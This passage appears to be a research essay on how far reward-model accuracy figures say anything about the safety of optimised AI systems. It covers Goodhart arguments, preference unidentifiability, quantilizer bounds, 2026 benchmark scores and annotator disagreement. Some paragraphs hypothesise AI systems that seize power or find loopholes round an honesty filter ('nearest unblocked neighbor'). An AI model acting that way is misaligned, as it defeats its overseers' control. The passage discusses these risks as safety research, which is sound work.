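The best reply is that the argument proves too much. Extremal Goodhart, as Carlsmith states it, applies to any difference in values, however small, so it would apply to differences between people too. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each ruin the universe by the other's standards. A person whose values shifted slightly after reading a book or falling in love would threaten the values they held the day before. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would produce futures far better than one full of paperclips. He calls the argument less than airtight, because its defenders would have to say when and why the correlation between the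 two value functions breaks down.

This reply means that an imperfect match isn't enough to predict a worthless future. It doesn't show that AI systems are safe, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, they may differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

Accuracy on ordinary requests is still somewhat informative. A reward model that often favours harmful answers to such requests will cause trouble even without extreme search. High accuracy makes that less likely, but it leaves the strange answers almost untested.

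### The figures measure closeness to the wrong target

A different objection applies even if the reward model predicts every label correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. They show that even a learner that can perfectly predict a person's behaviour in every situation can't work out what the person wants without further assumptions. For a reward model, perfect prediction of behaviour would roughly correspond to predicting every label.

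They model a person as two components. The reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those values into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour π, where p(R) = π, and has to find both p and R.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short: take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Suppose a labeler always chooses short answers over long ones. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

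- She wants short answers and chooses what she wants.
- She wants long answers and always chooses the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference and chooses short answers out of habit.

These explanations all predict the same choices, so more observations can't separate them. The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The theorem bounds regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best policy for a given reward function. If the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function is 100, then every policy has a regret of at least 50 under some reward function. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so the learner can't exclude a loss of that size.

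Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. An explanation in which she values nothing and just acts as she does is hardly longer than the behaviour. A sensible explanation takes more information because it has to separate her values from her biases. The reversed explanation, in which she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and plans backwards, is about as simple as the sensible one because it only adds two minus signs.

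This measure of simplicity, too, depends on the choice of computer language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusions hold for any "reasonable" language, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of "reasonable".

Reward models avoid the problem by using the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes a planner whose mistakes are random, but real mistakes can be systematic. Suppose labelers choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. They might, on reflection, rate the longer answer 1 point higher. Or they might rate the shorter one 0.5 higher, but have a habit of favouring length that adds 1.5 to the longer answer's score when they choose. Both explanations predict the same choices, but the longer answer is better under the first and the shorter one under the second.

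This limits Grace's claim that the error shrinks with data. More comparisons bring the reward model closer to the gap of 1. If the preference people would endorse is −0.5, held-out accuracy can improve while the model stays just as far from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give the best reply to their own result. They think the learner needs "normative assumptions" about the person's values or planning, which observation alone can't provide. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge each other to be irrational, and they often agree in those judgments, which suggests that they share many of the assumptions. A researcher might assume, for example, that a doctor's verdict after reading a full case deserves more weight than a quick choice by someone without medical training. Agreement between labelers and experts would then be evidence about the labelers' mistakes.

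The theorem also covers every possible reward function, including ones that nobody takes seriously, such as one where labelers secretly want the opposite of everything they choose. The result therefore shows that the figures need an assumption before they can measure closeness to endorsed preferences, but it does not show that the labels are far from those preferences. Estimating that distance requires other evidence, such as what labelers choose after they learn more.

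### The figures are usable if optimisation is limited

The most direct way to connect an average error with the behaviour of an optimised system is to limit how strongly the system selects. A quantilizer does this by picking at random from the top fraction q of ordinary options, such as the answers a language model would normally give, as ranked by the proxy. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, because the probability of the options that remain is simply rescaled to add up to 1. So if a share p of ordinary options are seriously bad,

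probability of a seriously bad choice ≤ p / q

The bound holds however wrong the proxy is. Suppose one ordinary answer in 10,000 is disastrous:

| Fraction the system selects from | Highest possible chance of a disastrous answer |
|---|---|
| All answers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top tenth | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top hundredth | 1 in 100 |
| Top ten-thousandth | 1 (no guarantee) |

A similar bound applies when a system generates n answers and picks the highest-scoring one. No answer becomes more than n times as likely, so picking the best of 100 raises the chance of a disastrous answer by at most a factor of 100.

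Held-out accuracy can't stand in for p, because it doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. To estimate p, researchers would have to inspect a random sample of ordinary answers and count the disastrous ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is disastrous, they would need to inspect about 30,000 without finding any. They would also need judges who can recognise a disastrous answer, so the objection about endorsed preferences still applies. The bound also covers only a single choice, so a system with a bound of one in 1,000 could be expected to make up to one disastrous choice in every 1,000 decisions.

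In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith offers a different way to limit the damage. He accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a nearly worthless future, but he denies that developers need to build systems with such goals. They can aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, even when seizing power would help with a task. These motivations apply to the action being considered, not to the long-term state of the world. For example, an honest system of this kind wouldn't lie now to prevent five lies later.

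He expects motivations like these to tolerate more error. One system might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second system isn't necessarily dangerous, because the concepts only have to overlap in situations that actually arise. Similarly, two honest people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about honesty in bizarre hypothetical cases, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to lie in it.

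Carlsmith compares this with the difference between recognising a cat and creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably in new photographs even though its concept of a cat differs from a person's. A small difference matters more when a system searches for whatever fits the concept best. He thinks honesty should work like a filter that rejects dishonest actions and leaves the choice among the rest to other criteria, so the system doesn't have to find the most honest action possible.

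Measured error rates are more informative about a filter than about a goal. Suppose one action in 1,000 that a system considers is dangerous, and its filter wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous actions. Then one considered action in 100,000 is both dangerous and accepted. This calculation extends Carlsmith's argument, since he doesn't discuss the four figures. It assumes that the system doesn't search for actions the filter wrongly accepts.

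Carlsmith calls the danger of such a search the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. A system that pursues a long-term goal and is forbidden to lie might find a way to gain power without technically lying. The filter can also fail because it has too little weight, in which case the system lies when enough is at stake. Too much weight would make the system so cautious that it is much less useful. These problems arise even if the system's concept of honesty exactly matches a human one, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't remove them.

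Developers may also accept limits on optimisation. Grace points out that if full maximisation tends to be destructive, buyers who can't specify their goals perfectly have an incentive to prefer systems that stop short of it. She still expects the market to produce systems more goal-directed than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the limits won't last as systems become more capable. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, they argue that practically every choice a superintelligence makes will be extreme by today's standards, just as almost everything a person can eat in a technological civilisation would have been an extreme option for their ancestors. The best solutions to a problem also tend to lie at the extremes, so a system that reliably solves very hard problems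 may have to choose options that aren't ordinary. A quantilizer has the same difficulty, because choosing from the best of a million ordinary plans won't cure a disease if none of them would.

Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but doesn't think it has to. Developers could increase a system's capabilities where it has no opportunity to seize power, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. Its inputs would still change between testing and use, but perhaps not radically. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate capability, whose options people can still restrict. For superintelligent systems, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations that happen to produce safe behaviour, and he wants early AI systems to help find an alternative.

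### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about five questions that measurements can at least partly answer. The size of the error on ordinary pairs matters most for Grace's view and for the quantilizer bound, which multiplies the error rate. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a very low rate without changing their conclusion. They would have more reason to reconsider if true value kept rising under much stronger optimisation than developers use today.

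Disagreement between annotators widens Grace's range of acceptable values only if it comes from different values, so low agreement caused by carelessness does not excuse a reward model's errors. A close fit to the labels is worth less the further the labels are from considered judgment.

| Question | Answer that makes the figures more useful | Answer that makes them less useful |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the error on ordinary pairs? | Mistakes are rare or minor, and fall with more data | Serious mistakes persist despite more data |
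| What does disagreement between annotators mean? | Mostly random slips, which cancel out over many labels | Conflicting values that one score can't represent |
| How far are labels from considered judgment? | More information and reflection change few verdicts | Labelers make the same mistakes in the same direction |
| How does the error grow on new inputs? | Gradually, so that tests on nearby inputs give warning | Abruptly, on inputs that no test included |
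| How does the error grow under optimisation? | Slowly enough to predict from weaker optimisation | True value collapses while the score continues to rise |

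## How often reward models pick the preferred answer on test pairs

Researchers measure the error on ordinary pairs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, each with answers labeled to show which is better. The best accuracies reported in 2026 papers range from about 71% on one benchmark to about 94% on another, and the same reward model's scores can differ by more than 20 points between benchmarks.

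### Where the pairs and labels come from

RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its prompts and answers come from existing tests of language models. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) puts its size at 2,985 pairs, which cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), smaller models wrote the rejected answers, which would make many of them easy to spot.

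RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts but makes the answers harder to tell apart. It inserts errors into some answers and varies the length and style of both right and wrong ones. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes at three levels of difficulty. A reward model that has learned to favour long, well-formatted answers will do badly when the wrong answer is longer and better formatted.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, has two parts with different kinds of labels. The human preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The correctness part uses right and wrong answers to five existing tests, which cover science, mathematics, general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

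RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and Malik and colleagues built the wrong answers differently in each. For the Focus domain, they had a language model answer a slightly altered prompt, so the wrong answers are fluent but off topic. One prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected answer discusses the environmental damage instead. For mathematics, they checked every example by hand. For factual questions, they discarded about 30% of the examples because their two AI judges disagreed. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the questions a reward model is most likely to get wrong.

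The sixth domain, Ties, is the only one that takes the size of the score gap into account. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all seven above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among the right answers. Otherwise training would push a system towards "red" over "green" more strongly than towards "green" over a wrong answer.

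### The highest scores of 2026

On the original RewardBench, the reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) scores 93.6%, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists an older reward model at 93.8%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation and as favouring reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4.

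The highest score on RewardBench 2 comes from a language model acting as a judge. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a written procedure and a library of checklists, scoring rules and tools, and it scored 85.0%. It scored 86.0% when they also supplied material for particular test questions, such as reference answers or the output of a checking program. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model from 2025, scored 84.1%. It had the best RM-Bench score in their comparison, 92.8%, ahead of Skill-RM at 91.5%.

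Scores on PPE's human preferences are much lower. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 70.6%, from a related Skywork model. Nobody appears to keep a checked record of scores across all these benchmarks, and the published tables often omit the newest systems. Both of these 2026 comparisons include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, but none of the leading commercial models of 2026, so the strongest AI judges available might score higher.

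### Why one reward model scores 84% and 62%

Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on all of these benchmarks. For the first in their list, they trained Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on two public preference datasets. The last column below rescales its score so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | Score from guessing | Reward model's score | Distance covered from guessing to perfection |
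|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 50% | 83.7% | 67% |
| RM-Bench | 2 | 50% | 69.1% | 38% |
| RewardBench 2 | Usually 4 | About 25% | 68.5% | 58% |
| PPE, human preferences | 2 | 50% | 61.8% | 24% |

The scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are almost equal, but random guessing scores twice as high on RM-Bench. RewardBench 2's 68.5% can also correspond to a higher accuracy on pairs, because each prompt has four answers and the reward model fails if it scores any of the three wrong ones above the right one. If it does this with only one wrong answer in each failed prompt, it still ranks 89.5% of the pairs correctly. If it does this with all three, it ranks 68.5% correctly. (This ignores Ties, which has a different scoring rule.) The extra answers could therefore explain anywhere from none to all of the drop from RewardBench's 83.7%.

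On RMB, another benchmark, adding candidate answers can lower accuracy a lot. The reward model of Wang and colleagues picks the most helpful answer 80.0% of the time from two candidates and 68.2% from three. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a language model used as a judge scores 77.7% on RMB's pairs and 59.7% on its larger sets. But on PPE's correctness questions, the score of Wang and colleagues' model rises from 51.2% with two sampled answers to 57.6% with 32. These sets can presumably contain several right answers or none, so a larger set is more likely to include one that the model can identify.

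RewardBench and RM-Bench both use pairs of answers and share a pool of prompts, so the fall in accuracy from 83.7% on RewardBench to 69.1% on RM-Bench probably comes from RM-Bench's subtler errors and misleading style. When Malik and colleagues built their factual questions, they found that reward models had more trouble detecting errors that language models made naturally than errors that language models had been told to make. A benchmark full of deliberate errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model detects natural ones.

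The low score on PPE's human preferences is partly due to unreliable labels. No reward model can match every vote when voters disagree, so the score needs a correction for this before it can measure the model's error. But unreliable labels aren't the whole explanation, because the same reward model scores only 61.6% on PPE's correctness part, where the labels come from questions with known answers.

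Benchmarks with different average scores could still agree on which reward models are better. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preferences across their 17 reward models. But the 17 include three weak models that they deliberately trained on reversed preferences, one of which scores only 6.1% on RewardBench 2. Without those three, the correlation calculated from their published scores is about 0.46, while the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench stays at about 0.90. Among reasonably good reward models, the two RewardBench versions, which test correctness, mostly agree with each other but are a much weaker guide to agreement with human votes.

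In a more extreme case from Wang and colleagues' comparison, the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats GPT-4o on RewardBench 2, 76.7% to 64.9%. On PPE's human preferences, GPT-4o scores 67.7% and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The apparent benefit of a larger model can also depend on the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters beats one with 70 billion on every benchmark tested except RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

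### Mistakes that count the same

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Imagine two reward models that each rank 980 of 1,000 test pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 98%. Model A's 20 mistakes are all near-ties, such as two good summaries of which one is slightly clearer. Model B's 20 mistakes are all on questions about medicine, where it prefers an answer with a dangerous dose to a safe one. Suppose the better summary is worth 0.01 more than the other and the safe medical answer is worth 1 more than the dangerous one. If a system always gives the higher-scoring answer, the losses are:

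| | Accuracy | Value lost per mistake | Total loss over 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 98% | 1 | 20 |

Model B has the same accuracy but does 100 times as much damage. Even this comparison leaves out the size of each score gap, which affects how strongly training pushes a system towards the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about how confident a reward model is when it makes mistakes. Their model produces many possible scores for each answer, so they can measure its uncertainty about a pair by how often the two answers' scores would come out in the opposite order. When they dropped the 30% of RMB pairs on which the model was least certain, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% on harmlessness. These figures imply that the dropped pairs contained about 57% of the helpfulness mistakes but only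 about 42% of the harmlessness mistakes, so most of the harmlessness mistakes were on pairs where the model was relatively confident. The results cover one reward model on one benchmark and don't show how serious each mistake was.

The overall score also depends on how a benchmark weights its domains. RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on the 160 prompts that test precise instructions. Its average over domains is 84.1%, but it would score about 88.7% if every prompt counted equally. Neither weighting reflects how often people ask each kind of question or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

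Reporting the domains separately helps, but rare mistakes remain a problem. The same Skywork model scores 96.7% on the 450 safety prompts, so it gets about 15 wrong. In one example from this domain, the user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the preferred answer is a refusal. Failing that prompt lowers the score as much as failing a far more dangerous one. Even with a perfect score on 450 randomly drawn prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.7%, or one in 150, at 95% confidence.

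### Accuracy on what one person wants

A reward model that learns what most people like may still choose badly for a particular user. To test this, Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions, each asked by a different person, from a dataset that also lists what each person wanted from an answer. The questions concern arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Gemini-3-Flash, a language model from Google, wrote one answer that followed the person's list and one that avoided it. The answer that follows the list is labeled as preferred, so the label doesn't record a choice by the user.

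Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. For meeting the personal criteria, the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Most tests then gave the reward models only the question and the answers, without the list or any information about the user:

| Judge | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
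| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Better of two simple classifiers that use only style | 65.0% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the user's profile and list | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash's 75.9% on lifestyle questions is the highest score without the list. The Skywork model ranks only about 69% of these pairs correctly overall, although it picks the right answer out of four on most of RewardBench 2.

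Ma and colleagues attribute the scores above 50% to an overlap between personal preferences and common sense. For example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider useful. Annotators also rated the rejected answers about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a reward model could choose correctly without any information about the user.

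Style might also explain part of the result. Ma and colleagues treat the classifiers' failure to exceed 65% as evidence against this, but the Skywork model does only slightly better on two of the three subjects. That comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which were trained on answers from this benchmark. In a better test, another language model reworded every answer. The average accuracy of six reward models, including Skywork's, changed by at most 2.1 points, so they probably don't rely much on exact wording.

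Gemini-3-Flash makes very few mistakes when it is given the user's list of wishes. This suggests that the main difficulty is finding out what the person wants, although Gemini has an advantage on this test because it wrote the answers from the same lists. But accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added up to ten relevant items from a user's history to the prompt. Using a separate model to first turn the history into a predicted list of wishes recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above the level without any history.

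## Whether disagreement between annotators is noise or a difference in values

When a reward model disagrees with a labeler about a test pair, the model may be wrong, the labeler may be wrong, or there may be no answer that suits everyone. How much of the disagreement counts as model error depends on which explanation is right. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points). They also split the labelers into five groups and held out each group in turn, training a reward model on the other four. The models matched the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out labelers 69.6% of the time.

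The reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. These percentages are consistent with an error of less than 1% and with one of more than 25%, so they don't show that the model was almost as good as it could be.

### Three explanations of the same figures

**Independent slips.** Suppose each pair has an answer that every labeler would prefer on a careful reading, and each labeler independently picks it with probability p. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

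p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

This gives p ≈ 0.836, so a labeler slips on about 16.4% of pairs. If the reward model picks the better answer with probability a, it matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.724 gives

a = (0.724 − 0.164) / 0.672 ≈ 0.83

The model's real error is then about 17%, although it disagrees with 27.6% of the labels. The labeler is wrong in about half of those disagreements.

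**Random choices on close calls.** Suppose instead that labelers always agree on clear pairs and choose at random on the rest. For them to agree 72.6% of the time, about 45% of pairs must be clear and 55% decided at random. A model can match at most half of the random choices on average, so one that matches 72.4% of all labels must be right on more than 99% of the clear pairs. Nearly all of its mismatches are then on pairs where no labeler has a preference.

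Suppose nobody slips, but 84% of labelers share one set of values and the other 16% prefer the opposite answer on every pair. Two random labelers still agree about 72.6% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for slips, so the reward model matches the majority's preferences on 83% of pairs and the minority's on only 17%. A reward model that learned the majority's values perfectly would be wrong for the minority on every pair.

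Total opposition is unrealistic, but two equally large camps could produce the same percentages as the coin tosses if they agreed on 45% of pairs and disagreed on the other 55%. The model would then go against half the people on every contested pair, so its error for an average person would be about 27%.

| Explanation | Reward model's error |
|---|---|
| Independent slips | 17% |
| Coin tosses on 55% of pairs | Under 1% of clear pairs; no right answer on the rest |
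| Camps of 84% and 16%, opposed on every pair | 17% for the majority, 83% for the minority |
| Equal camps, opposed on 55% of pairs | About 27% for an average person |

Sampling error matters much less than whether disagreement is explained by noise or by a difference in values. If annotators' slips are independent, moving the agreement rate up or down by 1.5 points keeps the model's estimated accuracy between about 82% and 85%.

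Adding a third labeler for each comparison doesn't help distinguish between the explanations in the table. When three people each choose one of two answers, either all agree or exactly two of the three pairs of labelers disagree. The share of unanimous verdicts therefore follows from the pairwise agreement rate, and it is 59% under every explanation. Ten labelers per comparison would help more, because all ten would agree on about 17% of comparisons if everyone makes mistakes independently, but on about 45% if the disagreement comes from coin tosses.

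Another test is to show labelers the same pair twice, some weeks apart. Labelers who make mistakes or guess at random would contradict themselves about 27% of the time, while labelers with fixed preferences never would. Real labelers would probably fall in between, and how often they repeat their earlier choice would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

The drop from 72.4% to 69.6% on unseen labelers suggests that labelers differ in systematic ways. Random mistakes have no pattern specific to a group, so a model can't learn one group's mistakes and then do worse on another group. Rotating which group was left out also makes it unlikely that the drop came from more careless labelers. But a small drop doesn't show that differences in values are small. The reward model has no information about who labeled each pair, so if every group contains the same mix of labelers with opposing values,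 accuracy on a new group doesn't fall at all.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate team that supplied no training data and took no screening test. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the training labelers did. If all disagreement came from independent slips, this would mean they slipped on 13% of pairs, compared with 16% for the training labelers. Another possible explanation is the screening, which selected the training labelers partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. People who weigh more considerations may disagree more often without being less careful.

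### Why people give different verdicts

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the causes under the data, which may be ambiguous; the task, which may have unclear instructions or a poor interface; and the annotators, who may differ in background and preferences or make mistakes. The survey also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The causes can interact. If people from different communities tend to read an ambiguous sentence differently, the ambiguity looks like a conflict of values.

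Labels can also differ because of the task's instructions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could follow both instructions perfectly and reverse their judgment of responses to a harmful request.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines pairs of chatbot answers on which annotators disagreed. Its list of causes comes from a manual analysis of 100 random cases from each of two datasets, followed by a check in which three researchers classified another 50 from each. Sometimes the prompt was underspecified, and the two answers addressed different but reasonable interpretations. In other cases, the annotators differed over how much detail they wanted or how to organise the answer. They also disagreed over refusals, whether the model refused for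 safety reasons or because of its limited capabilities, and over which of two refusals was better.

Few of these causes are slips, and not all of them are differences in values. An underspecified prompt creates disagreement because the labeler doesn't know what the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers had to infer what customers intended. Labelers who knew what the customer wanted might agree. A taste for short answers is a real difference between people, but usually a minor one. Disagreement about whether to refuse a dangerous request can have serious consequences.

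The method may also undercount carelessness. The researchers inferred the reasons from the texts, and almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a reason will usually find one even if the annotator had stopped paying attention.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how researchers treat disagreement should depend on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, there is one right number, and any other answer is noise. Image classification allows clear guidelines, but some images are still ambiguous. Judging whether a text is sexist or political draws on people's own experiences and beliefs, so researchers should record the disagreement and use it. Some of that disagreement is still noise, because annotators can get tired or misread instructions on any task.

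Comparisons of chatbot answers range across this whole scale. Annotators may compare two programs that differ only in whether they run, or two eulogies that differ only in tone. A single agreement rate for a dataset with both kinds of comparison therefore averages over cases where disagreement means different things.

### Agreement after discussion and clearer instructions

If disagreement comes mainly from oversights, annotators should agree more after they discuss their judgments. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, had three annotators with doctorates independently rank long research reports written by AI systems. Agreement was initially 63% and rose to about 85% after the annotators discussed the inconsistent rankings.

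Discussion thus removed about 60% of the disagreement. Part of what it removed was probably noise, because annotators can easily miss an error in a report several thousand words long. But people also give way to confident colleagues. A second private ranking some days later would show whether the annotators had really changed their minds. They also worked from the same detailed rubrics, which left less room for personal values than an ordinary comparison does.

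When discussion produced no consensus, Liu and colleagues discarded the case, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages, with no clear winner. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs a right answer, but accuracy on the remaining pairs does not measure how a reward model handles cases where informed people still disagree.

Better instructions have a similar effect. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images, with three experts judging each example. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct in 61% of cases. This rose to 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues revised the instructions. When the experts compared two answers and could also declare a tie, the rate of "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%.

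The correctness figures convert to pairwise agreement of about 74% before the revision and 83% after it. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each expert's error rate would have fallen from 15% to 9%. It seems unlikely that the experts became that much more careful, because the revision mainly changed what they were asked to do. The new instructions told them to concentrate on major, objective errors and omissions. In the pilot, some had marked answers down over details that the image didn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revision made these disputes irrelevant to the ratings but didn't resolve them.

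This is an improvement if nobody cares about the liquid, but it is a problem when the instructions exclude something people do care about. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary case about researchers who sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to achieve high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series. The annotators had learned to apply the definition consistently, but few viewers would have agreed with the result.

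### Where disagreements occur in HelpSteer3

Annotators with opposed values should sometimes express strong preferences in opposite directions, while annotators guessing between answers they find about equally good should not. HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, allows a partial test because its annotators rate how strongly they prefer one answer, from 1 to 3. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set aside one annotator's verdict at a time and, when the remaining annotators agreed on the better answer, checked whether that verdict matched theirs.

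| Average strength of the other annotators' preference | Verdicts tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

All 118 dissenting verdicts fell on pairs where the other annotators had only a weak preference. Random mistakes at a fixed rate, or groups of annotators with opposite values on important questions, should also have produced some dissent on pairs with strong preferences. The pattern fits much better with annotators disagreeing because the choice was close.

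But overall agreement is high enough to need explaining. The counts imply that all three annotators chose the same answer on about 95% of the pairs with three verdicts. That makes pairwise agreement almost 97%, compared with 72.6% for InstructGPT. The dataset's creators may have removed conflicting verdicts before releasing it. If so, they might have removed the strong disagreements that would reveal opposed camps.

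Even perfect agreement on a pair doesn't show that a mistake there would be serious, because agreement can come from low noise rather than a large difference in quality, as Khorasani and colleagues note.

### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Random noise in the labels does less damage to a reward model than one might expect. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a related dataset with seven labels ranging from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with random ones and tested the results on two benchmarks they had left unchanged:

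| Training labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A random label reverses the verdict only three times in seven, because three of the seven levels favour the original winner and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels with random ones therefore reverses only about 21% of the verdicts. Reversing 16.4%, the slip rate estimated for InstructGPT's labelers, would require replacing about 38%. On these results, that much extra noise might lower the RewardBench score by between 4 and 9 points.

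Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% of the labels replaced matches the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. Small differences in these results may be due to chance. For example, the score on RewardBench's reasoning questions falls to 61.9% with half the labels replaced, then rises to 72.4% with three quarters replaced.

Another test shifted labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label was shifted. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference, but it can't reverse one. The test therefore shows that the model is robust to differences in how annotators use the scale, but not that it is robust to disagreement about which answer is better.

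Random slips cancel out because they favour no particular kind of answer. A slip rate of 16.4% shrinks the score gap between two answers but leaves the better one ahead, and more labels make the estimated order more likely to be right. Shared biases don't cancel out, and neither do the choices of a minority with different values, although those choices may look like noise in the overall agreement rate.

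### One score for people who want different things

Even when annotators disagree because their values differ, the usual approach reduces their split votes to a single majority label, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). A 60–40 split then enters training just like a unanimous verdict. Developers can instead train on the vote share, but the fitted score gap still can't distinguish two groups with firm, opposing preferences from a mild preference that everyone shares.

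Much of this disagreement depends on facts about people that the reward model doesn't receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. Imagine that someone asks a chatbot how to repair a leaking tap. Of the people who ask, 60% have done repairs before and 40% are beginners. Three possible answers have these invented values for them:

| Answer | Experienced users | Beginners | Average value |
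|---|---|---|---|
| Terse technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Step-by-step guide | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Advice to call a plumber | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Suppose everyone always chooses the answer that suits them better, and developers collect the same number of votes on each pair. The terse instructions get 60% of the votes against the guide and 60% against the plumber advice. Everyone prefers the guide to the plumber advice.

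A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each answer ranks the answers by their average share of votes, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, and an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins. Here the guide averages 70% of the votes, the terse instructions 60% and the plumber advice 20%. The guide therefore scores highest, about 0.3 above the terse instructions, which implies that 58% of people prefer it to them, but 60% actually prefer the terse instructions.

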